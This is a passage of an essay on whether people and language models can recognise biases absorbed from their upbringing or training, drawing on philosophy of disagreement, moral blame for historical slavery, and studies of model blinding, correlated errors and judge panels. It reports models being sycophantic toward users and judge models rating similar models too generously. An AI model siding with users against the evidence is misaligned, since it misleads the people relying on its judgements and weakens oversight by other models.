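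Foreign news taught the same students more about censored events but made their forecasts worse. They may have made the mistake that Enke studied. The *New York Times* reports on pollution, debt and labour unrest in China because they are news, and a reader who takes its stories as a fair sample of the Chinese economy will be too gloomy. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a handful of forecasts for one year is a small sample. Chen and Yang also caution that students whose views move towards those of people who already read foreign news are not necessarily moving towards the truth.

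The students also came to trust foreign outlets more and domestic ones less. That may have been justified, since the foreign outlets reported events that the domestic ones had to leave out. But it isn't evidence that the students had become more alert to slant in general, which would include asking what the *New York Times* leaves out.

Research on introspection suggests why people might come to see the biases of their old home but not those of their new one. Ehrlinger and colleagues found that people were least willing to admit bias in a judgement they had just made. They suggest that people admit bias more readily in their past judgements because they can no longer examine what they were thinking, so they rely on general ideas about bias, as they do when judging other people. If so, people who leave home could judge their former opinions almost as they would a stranger's, but still check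 their current ones by introspection and find nothing wrong. Similarly, conversations with talkie changed people's opinion of the past without clearly making them reconsider their own values.

This would explain why so many people sincerely report that they saw the biases of their upbringing only after they left. It would also mean that people could report the same thing after moving from a fairly accurate environment to a worse one, as someone who joins a cult may do. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to ask the same people about biases in both places, using questions with known answers.

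## Could someone who never left have known better?

People who never leave home can still learn that they would probably hold different beliefs if they had grown up elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to doubt those beliefs. They also disagree about whether people in past societies should have seen that practices such as slavery were wrong when almost everyone around them accepted them.

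### The accident of birth

In his early twelfth-century autobiography, *Deliverance from Error*, the Persian theologian al-Ghazālī recalls noticing when he was young that the children of Christians grew up as Christians, the children of Jews as Jews and the children of Muslims as Muslims. Inherited beliefs then lost their hold on him. He thought that people can follow their parents blindly only while they don't know they are doing it. Once they know, he wrote, their conformity is like shattered glass, which nobody can patch, only melt down and reshape.

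Al-Ghazali wanted knowledge as certain as his knowledge that ten is more than three. He would still believe that even if someone who denied it turned a stick into a snake. His senses couldn't give him this certainty, because a star looks no bigger than a coin but geometry proves it is larger than the earth. Since reason could correct the senses, he thought something beyond reason might correct reason. He couldn't rule this out, because any proof would have to use reason, and he remained a sceptic for nearly two months. He said he recovered through a light from God rather than an argument.

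Al-Ghazālī came to doubt the beliefs he was raised with without first joining another community. But he ended up defending the religion he was born into, so a critic could suspect that his upbringing still determined his conclusion.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill was less sure that knowing about such influences changes anyone. He observed that people trust the opinions of their own party, church or class even though they know that other countries and ages have thought the opposite. It never troubles them, he wrote, that the causes which made them Anglicans in London would have made them Buddhists or Confucians in Peking. Mill thought people can correct their errors through discussion and experience. To do this, they need to hear from opponents who are free to speak, but they don't always have to leave home to hear them.

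The modern debate often starts from an example by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, which *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) examines in detail. In 1961 Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. Most philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between analytic truths, which depend only on the meanings of words ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which depend on how the world is ("some bachelors own cats"). Most trained at Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction, rejected it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and he found this disturbing.

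### When an origin is a reason for doubt

His worry can be set out as an argument:

1. Cohen accepts the distinction because he studied at Oxford, and would have rejected it if he had studied at Harvard.
2. Having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.
3. People who learn that they hold a belief because of something that has no bearing on its truth should lose confidence in it.
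4. Cohen should therefore lose confidence in the distinction.

The word "because" in step 1 needs care, since a cause of a belief can also be a ground for it (White 2010, *You just believe that because*). White believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, and that memory both causes the belief and supports it. If Oxford had influenced Cohen only by teaching him better arguments, its influence would be no cause for worry. But Cohen thought that Harvard students had heard the same arguments, so this point doesn't help him much.

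Step 3 is too strong, because irrelevant factors have influenced nearly every belief. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went to the opposite extreme and thought that people with good reasons for a belief can count themselves lucky to have had an upbringing that led them to it. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even the best evidence that something has gone wrong. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on where the capital is.

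One could also resist step 3 by saying that the same evidence can support more than one rational conclusion, as it seems to when scientists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Cohen's belief might then have been rational at Oxford and the opposite belief rational at Harvard. Vavova answers that his schooling could still have led him to break his own standards of reasoning. A reviewer in New Left Review makes a related objection, that few people will call their beliefs irrational merely because a case they haven't heard might be just as strong. This objection applies better to the Marxism Cohen absorbed in childhood than to his views on analytic truths, since he had heard Harvard's case.

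Vavova proposes a weaker version of step 3, which she illustrates with an imaginary experiment. Participants watch a video and then read data on whether pets help elderly patients. They find the data convincing. Afterwards the experimenters reveal that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data, but won't say which half. Suppose people judge such data correctly 90% of the time without the cues and 50% of the time with them. Each participant's confidence should then be

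0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

however convincing the data still seem. Participants can't reply that the data really are convincing and that they must have been lucky, because those who saw the cues would say the same. The experimenters might also have been victims of hidden cues at some time, but they have no particular reason to think so and needn't revise anything.

Her principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it relies neither on the disputed belief nor on the arguments for it. Cohen had chosen Oxford more or less on a whim and considered the two schools equally good at training philosophers. If there is a fact about the distinction, one school's teaching had misled its students, and he couldn't tell which without relying on his own view. His confidence should therefore have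 fallen to near 50%. Vavova says he could have kept his belief if Quine had been charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer boring, because Harvard's students would then have been more likely to be swayed by a teacher's charm.

White holds that whatever force such worries have comes from disagreement. In Cohen's case he is largely right, because Cohen would have had no reason to suspect Oxford's teaching if Harvard had taught the same thing. But where the opinions came from affects how much the disagreement should count. If Oxford had produced 100 philosophers and Harvard 10, counting opinions would have favoured the distinction by ten to one. Once Cohen knew that students at both places mostly followed their teachers, the 100 opinions should have counted for little more than one.

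A belief's origin can also be a reason to doubt it when nobody disagrees. In one of Vavova's examples, a dictator has brainwashed a whole population. Nobody dissents, but anyone who discovered the brainwashing would have good reason to doubt the official beliefs. How much doubt such a discovery justifies depends on what it reveals about the reliability of the source. Learning only that people elsewhere were brought up differently and believe different things reveals much less about which upbringing went wrong.

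The principle stops working when an upbringing has shaped everything a person believes. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose other beliefs all rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set it aside, he would have nothing left to judge it by, which is an extreme form of epistemic circularity. Under a stricter principle, people would have to give up any belief they can't support independently, which would leave them where al-Ghazālī was during his two months of doubt. Vavova's principle doesn't require this Cohen to revise anything. That avoids general scepticism, but it also means that the more thoroughly a home has formed someone's beliefs, the less reason they may have to question them. Real homes rarely shape every belief, and people can usually check what they believe about the neighbours against something they learned separately.

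Many real cases fall between clear error and harmless influence. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi calls these "gray cases", where an irrelevant influence causes worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that the influence can still give a person a good reason to address the worry. For instance, a student who had heard only one side's account of Quine might read Quine.

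### Wrongs that nearly everyone accepted

Whether someone could have known better also bears on whether to blame them for their moral beliefs. In *Is Virtue Possible?* (1982), the philosopher Michael Slote argued that the ancient Greeks could not see that slavery was wrong because of the limits of their culture. Gideon Rosen made a similar claim in 2003 about a slave-owning Hittite lord, living in what is now Turkey more than 3,000 years ago. Rosen thought only a moral genius could have seen that slavery was wrong with the ideas available there.

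Rosen's argument extends a common view about ignorance of facts. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill and makes Mary fall. On the common view, John is directly to blame only if he knew what the button would do. If he didn't know, he can be to blame only because of some earlier fault, such as ignoring a warning sign.

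Rosen applies this to ignorance of right and wrong. The Hittite lord is to blame for owning slaves only if he is to blame for not knowing that slavery is wrong. That requires an earlier failure, such as neglecting to think about it. But perhaps he didn't know that he ought to think about it, in which case he has an excuse for that failure too. He is to blame only if, at some earlier point, he knowingly did wrong. We can seldom tell whether someone did, so Rosen concludes that we should seldom, if ever, be confident in blaming anyone.

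William FitzPatrick replies in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) that people can also be to blame for ignorance that comes from ordinary vices, such as laziness or arrogance, if we could reasonably have expected them to do better. Mason and Wilson, in *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (2017), agree that moral ignorance often comes from vice. They add that people are still to blame for what they do in such ignorance, even if their whole society shares it.

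Michele Moody-Adams gave the best-known answer to Slote in a 1994 article. She argued that people who seem unable to recognise a wrong often show "affected ignorance", meaning they choose not to know something they could easily have known. Free Greeks benefited from slavery, so they had a motive not to examine it. She also argued that anyone who has learned a language can question the customs they live under, because someone who can say "there are slaves" can also say "there are no slaves".

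Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility* (2001), answers her with the example of Aristotle, who did examine slavery. Aristotle knew of objections to it and concluded that some people were slaves by nature. He even imagined a world without slaves, in which tools worked by themselves, but this did not help him see how a real society could manage without slavery. Slavery also made the evidence against it hard to see, because an aristocrat who never worked beside slaves had little chance to learn what they were capable of.

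Aristotle's inquiry doesn't settle whether he was unable to see that slavery was wrong or wilfully blind to it, since motivated reasoning would also have led to a conclusion that suited a man of his class. Benson claims only that inability is at least as likely. His stronger example is a man born into slavery who partly accepts it because he was brought up to think of himself as another person's equipment. To look for reasons against slavery, he would first have to see it as an arrangement that people had made and could discuss, and it is hard to say where he would have got that idea. Benson adds that even if the man could have worked it out, nobody could fairly demand that he do so.

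People can also benefit from ignorance they didn't choose. *Knowing Better* argues that they should still have known better if the facts were ordinarily and easily knowable, because others suffer for their advantage. This standard excuses the slave, who gained little from his ignorance and had no easy way out of it. Whether it excuses Aristotle depends on how easily he could have found out what slaves were capable of.

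Aristotle's *Politics* mentions people who held that slavery was contrary to nature and rested on force. Some Greeks therefore recognised the wrong while living among it, which refutes the strict claim that nobody can see the bias of a society they still live in. Travel would not have helped them much, because slavery existed throughout the Greek world. Whether a given person was to blame for not seeing the wrong is a separate question.

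People who suffer a wrong sometimes feel that something is amiss but have no words for it. One of Miranda Fricker's examples in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she couldn't describe what had happened, so she gave "personal reasons" for leaving, and the office refused her claim. She then met a group of women who found they all had similar stories, and they decided to call what had happened to them "sexual harassment".

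Fricker calls a gap like this a hermeneutical injustice, meaning that people can't make sense of an important experience because they had too little part in forming their society's shared ideas. The women closed the gap without leaving their society. Each had an experience that the existing words didn't fit, and they needed to compare these experiences with one another. The slave in Benson's example might have lacked both the sense that something was wrong and the chance to discuss it.

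### Strangers, outsiders within and connected critics

Sociologists and philosophers have proposed several kinds of people who might be especially good at seeing what a society overlooks. In a 1908 essay, the German sociologist Georg Simmel proposed the stranger, someone who arrives from elsewhere and stays. Strangers have no part in local feuds or family loyalties, so they can judge more objectively. Simmel's example is the Italian cities that brought in judges from outside because every local man had ties to some faction. An outside judge has a clear advantage when people agree on what a fair judgment would be but can't trust one another to give it. He would be less useful for exposing a prejudice that his own city shared.

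In a 1944 essay on the stranger, Alfred Schutz, who had fled Austria after the Nazis took power, wrote that locals rely on "thinking as usual", a stock of habits they never need to examine. These habits don't work for newcomers, who have to study what everyone else takes for granted. But they study the place they have come to, not the one they left. Schutz's separate essay on returning soldiers, *The Homecomer* (1945), describes how home looks unfamiliar to them at first. He also thought that newcomers who settle in eventually stop noticing the new ways and are then no longer strangers. This fits the evidence that people detect bias more readily in their past judgments than in their present ones.

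In *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), Patricia Hill Collins described Black women who worked as servants in white American homes. They saw how the families behaved in private, which made it hard to believe in white superiority, but they knew they would never belong. Collins argued that Black women in sociology could use a similar position to notice what the discipline left out or distorted. Outsiders within have the advantage when a practice keeps the people who benefit from seeing the evidence against it, as slavery did with Aristotle.

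The slave in Benson's example was also an outsider within, yet he partly accepted slavery. One likely difference is that the women Collins describes had their own families and churches, where they heard a different account of who they were. Those communities helped them interpret what they saw of powerful people up close.

In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), Michael Walzer defends the connected critic, who belongs to a society and holds it to its own ideals. He compares two biblical prophets. Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, a foreign city whose way of life he knows little about. Amos tells the Israelites that by exploiting the poor they are breaking the covenant they claim to honour. Walzer prefers Amos, who can say in detail what is wrong and whose listeners already accept the standard he uses.

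The campaign against the Atlantic slave trade fits Walzer's account. According to Jorati (2024), eighteenth-century opponents of slavery argued from Christian theology, natural law and common sense, among other things, and many slave owners claimed to respect all of these. Frederick Douglass did the same in his Fourth of July speech of 1852, when he condemned American slavery by the principles of the Declaration of Independence. But Douglass had escaped from slavery and spent more than a year and a half in Britain and Ireland, so he had been both an outsider within and a stranger. His example doesn't show which position helped him most.

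Connected criticism works only if the society has an ideal that condemns the practice. Benson cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought most Greeks considered slavery neither just nor unjust, because they believed no society could survive without it. A critic who appealed to Greek ideas of justice would have had trouble persuading them, since they could admit that slavery was arbitrary and still call it necessary. News of a prosperous society without slaves would have been a better argument, and a traveller might have brought it if such a society had existed within reach.

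### Judging bias from one's own position

Someone who has left home still judges bias from their own standpoint, a further problem that Thomas Kelly discusses in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). Whether an opinion seems to depart from a standard such as accuracy depends on what the person judging it thinks is true.

Suppose the people of a town think newcomers commit 30% of its crimes. Someone who believes the true figure is 10% will think the town is biased against newcomers, and someone who believes it is 50% will think the town is biased in their favour. Those who believe it is 30% will see no bias, since nobody can believe both that the figure is 30% and that 30% is too high. Kelly argues that even perfectly rational people would therefore tend to see more bias in others than in themselves. This gives the bias blind spot another cause besides misplaced trust in introspection. People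 can still suspect that some of their opinions are biased, just as an author can believe every sentence in their book and still expect the book to contain a mistake.

Suppose a woman moves from the town to a city where people put the figure at 10%, and she comes to agree with them. She will now see the town's prejudice. Her family, if they are still sure of 30%, will think the city has biased her in favour of newcomers. Kelly holds that people accused of bias are often committed to thinking that their accusers are biased. A man who moved from the city to the town and adopted its opinion would say, as sincerely as she does, that he could see his old home's bias only after leaving it.

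The two of them can't both be right about the figure, so the feeling of finally seeing clearly isn't evidence that either of them is right. The woman may well be, but to be confident she needs a reason that doesn't depend on her new opinion. She might find one in reliable court records, or learn that the town's newspaper left out most crimes by locals while the city's reported everyone's. If her only reason is that her new neighbours agree with her, she is in the same position as Cohen at Oxford.

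## What would count as leaving for a model, and where does the comparison fail?

Leaving home helps mainly because it gives people information that their upbringing didn't shape. They can also get it without leaving. The woman who moved to the city could have checked the court records without moving, and students in Beijing and viewers of Fox News learned what their usual sources left out while staying at home. For a model, the counterpart to leaving would be getting information that doesn't share the biases of its training. Some of it might come from a copy of the model that lacks a certain detail, from real-world results or from a different model.

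### A copy that has not seen the detail

People find it hard to decide as if they didn't know something. Research on hindsight bias has found that people who know how an event turned out can't accurately estimate what they would have expected beforehand, even when researchers tell them to guard against the error. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness in two models, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, and tested a remedy that people don't have.

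The researchers took 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and wrote eight versions of each, in which the person was a man or a woman and was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. A ninth, blinded version left out race and gender and called the person "they". The researchers recorded the log-odds that the model would answer "yes" to each version, and measured how far these were from the log-odds for the blinded one.

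| Instruction to the model | Average distance from the blinded answer, Qwen2.5 7B | Average distance from the blinded answer, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 can turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79% or 21%. Every instruction increased the distance. The instructions reduced some differences between groups, and the one in the last row left no significant difference by race or gender. But a model can treat all groups alike and still decide each case differently from how it would have without the detail.

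An instruction to ignore a detail leaves it in the text, where it can still affect the model's calculations. To cancel the effect, the model would have to know the size and direction of its own bias, which models estimate poorly. On one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67. When told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race or gender, it favoured women by 1.95.

The remedy was a tool that let the model send a question to a fresh copy of itself, which saw only that question. When Christian and Mazor supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, both models mostly adopted it. Their answers were then closer to the blinded ones than they were with no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. The models were less reliable at using the tool themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted its copy 24% of the time, and a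 third of the questions it wrote revealed the person's gender through a pronoun. It never consulted the copy when told not to discriminate.

The same study covered sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to side with its user. The models received both parties' full accounts of 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing-up. The prompts differed only in the order of the accounts and the user's claim to be one of the parties. That claim raised GPT-4.1's support for the user's side by 9.34 on average, enough to take the chance of a favourable verdict from 1% to 99%. The average increase for Qwen was 16.10. When told not to be biased in the user's favour, GPT-4.1 favoured the other party by 5.94.

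Consulting a copy that knew the parties only by labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q" reduced the sycophancy without eliminating it. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The models had the blinded verdict, but they also still had the user's claim, which could have swayed the answer as it had before, so "knowingly" may be too strong. Both models are old, and they answered in a single word without reasoning first.

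A model and its blinded copy differ only in what they have seen, but people have no such copy. An employer can hide names from a second assessor, but if the two assessors disagree, the cause could be the name or any other difference between them.

The method's main limitation is that the copy has the same weights, so it has every bias that doesn't depend on the missing detail. If the hiring model's assessors had also marked down the second group's tests and references, a blinded copy would still answer 30%. A request for a story about a nurse contains no gender to remove. Someone also has to suspect the right detail, and a school or dialect may reveal it even after redaction. Christian and Mazor add that fairness sometimes requires knowing the removed detail. Blinding can expose the effect of a known detail, but unlike leaving home, it adds no information about the world.

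### Results that opinion can't change

The rules of the board game Go determine who has won, whatever the players believe about good moves. Earlier versions of the program AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a version that started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

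In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. The weaker player would have scored higher on a test of how well each network matched the experts, for the same reason that the hiring model passed a test on the assessors' own records.

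AlphaGo Zero arrived at many human Go conventions on its own, which suggests that those conventions were sound. For a time it favoured a standard corner sequence that professionals often play, then replaced it with a variation nobody had known. It was slow to learn "ladders", a way of capturing stones that people learn as beginners.

But AlphaGo Zero never had human habits to overcome, so it is more like someone brought up elsewhere than someone who left. AlphaGo Master, which used human games and had beaten the best professionals 60–0 online, is closer to the person who left. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11. Master also relied on features of the game chosen by people, so the human games may not explain the whole gap.

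In mathematics, a proof can overturn an opinion however many people hold it. One problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Mathematicians had conjectured that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), which means it grows barely faster than n. In May 2026 a model from OpenAI disproved this, which the mathematician Noga Alon called surprising. Another mathematician, Melanie Matchett Wood, told Scientific American that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture. She thinks the experts who assembled to examine the model's answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one.

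In October 2026, an assumption used across theoretical computer science was disproved in the same way. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. It states that any algorithm for the problem needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, researchers had studied the hypothesis since 1999 because it implied that many other problems were hard. OpenAI's AI found a faster algorithm and a proof that a computer could check.

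Both cases are good evidence that a checkable answer can overturn a belief or assumption that is common in the text models learn from. They are weaker evidence that a model overcame its own bias, because the models may not have expected the mistaken answer to be right.

Most social and moral biases have no such score. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) paired résumés with job descriptions. They had to treat their own ratings of 450 of these pairs as the correct answers, and they note that such judgements are subjective. An employer could instead measure how people perform once hired, but that takes months and leaves out everyone the employer turned away. Those measurements can also reflect prejudice. If customers avoid salespeople from one group, a model rewarded for predicting sales will learn to recommend against hiring people from that group,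 and the sales results will keep supporting its recommendations.

Some biases include a measurable factual error. If a model overestimates the share of nurses who are women, people can use census data to correct it, but they would still have to decide whether fiction should match the actual share.

### Asking another model

A second model is useful as an outsider only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Levine and colleagues doubt that modern models differ very much. They write that these models are closely related, however varied their behaviour, because all of them have learned from the web. Some learned from it directly, and others through distillation, which trains one model on another's output, or through text that models wrote.

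Kim and colleagues measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the agreement, since good models would then agree on a right answer that was marked wrong.

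Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Their measure builds on

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often that would happen if their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The researchers' full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of the models' confidence.

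Shared mistakes lead a model to score similar models too generously. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found that models more similar to the judge still tended to get higher scores after controlling for accuracy.

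They also make a panel of models less informative than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 of the items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't show which model was right.

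Choosing models that differ helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen for their diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten sets of questions. The improvement was smallest on TruthfulQA, at 0.18 fewer wrong answers per 100. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, so of the ten sets it comes closest to testing for a bias absorbed from human text. A difference this small on one set is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if the models share training data.

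Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity helps so little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 4% of them. Using simple classifiers that read the models' hidden states, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Those correlations would raise the 4% to 9.8% and 8.2% respectively. In their data, pairing models across families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and slightly increased it with another.

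They also tested a way to catch shared errors without knowing the right answers. Both models judge a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they are both wrong about one of them. But if both accept the first and reject the second, they are wrong but consistent, and the check can't distinguish them from two models that are right. For the models' written answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both accepted. The rest are like a consistent bias that both models share, which no search for contradictions can find.

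Groups of people may have more varied blind spots than groups of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, however. The gap might be smaller if people answered the same questions, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction.

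Models can learn from one another where they differ. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller "teacher" models that had specialised in a task. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their teachers' 79.2%. They gained more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's. But even a fairly different teacher can't correct an error that both models learned from the web.

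A model trained on different data might provide an outside view. Talkie, trained on text published before 1931, is one of the few candidates, although the web data used to train other models also contains many old books. Levine and colleagues used mainly English sources because they could check them properly, and they plan to add other languages partly to represent more perspectives. Talkie could expose assumptions that became common after 1930, as it seems to have done for the people who talked with it, but it would not reveal assumptions found in both periods.

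### Is a model an insider?

The comparison with leaving home fits a model trained on the web poorly, because it assumes the model has encountered only one community's views. Al-Ghazālī saw that Christian, Jewish and Muslim children each kept their parents' faith, but a web corpus contains each religion's arguments for itself and against the others. Cohen wondered what he would have believed if he had gone to Harvard, while a present-day model has probably been trained on papers from both sides of that dispute.

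Developers can also study a model in ways that would be impossible with a person. A developer who keeps a model's earlier version can ask both versions the same question, as Bladon and Bent did with base and chat models, whereas someone who has left her town has to reconstruct her old opinions from memory. Researchers could give talkie and its twin different training text, but they can't assign children to different upbringings. They can also repeat one decision many times and change a single word. These comparisons would answer much of what studies of people who left home couldn't settle.

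However, most of this is work that people do on a model. Christian and Mazor gave models a way to consult a blinded copy, but the models rarely used it unless an instruction called for it. A model's advantage over an insider therefore belongs partly to the people who study it.

The comparison is also partly right. A mixture of many societies' writing still over-represents people who write and whose writing reaches the web. Training also doesn't require a model to apply the criticisms in its data. A model that predicts text well will produce a criticism of the stereotype when it continues an essay about nursing, and the stereotype when it continues an old novel. Both predictions may be accurate, so nothing in pretraining pushes the model to use one to correct the other. People can also know of criticisms without applying them to their own habits, as Aristotle did with objections to slavery.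 Models also reported a habit less often when it had been present throughout the training of an introspection adapter. Being an insider is therefore a matter of degree, and a model is most like one when a bias varies little across its data or when nothing prompts it to use the criticisms it has learned.

People who move abroad change with what they meet there, but a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed. This difference doesn't clearly favour either people or models. If a user gives a model court records that contradict its view of newcomers, it may use them for the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation starts without them unless the system has saved notes. The evidence can therefore correct the model's answer without removing its bias. However, fixed weights also keep the model from gradually adopting the slant of its new surroundings, as people may when they move, and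 they let investigators test the same model again.

A model also has no home to be loyal to, so it lacks one source of human bias. People who criticise their town may lose friends there, and the free Greeks who defended slavery profited from it. Pretraining can still make a model biased, since a slant in the text is enough. Later training can also produce behaviour that resembles loyalty, such as GPT-4o's preference for its own name or the tendency to side with the user.

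Attachment and personal experience can also help people see what is wrong. Walzer's connected critic knows a society's ideals from living by them. Carmita Wood and the women she met could recognise a wrong from their own experience before it had a name. Pretraining on text gives a model only what people have already put into words. Games and mathematical proofs can supply results that contradict the text, but someone would have to recognise a wrong like the one Wood suffered before anyone could devise a similar test for it.
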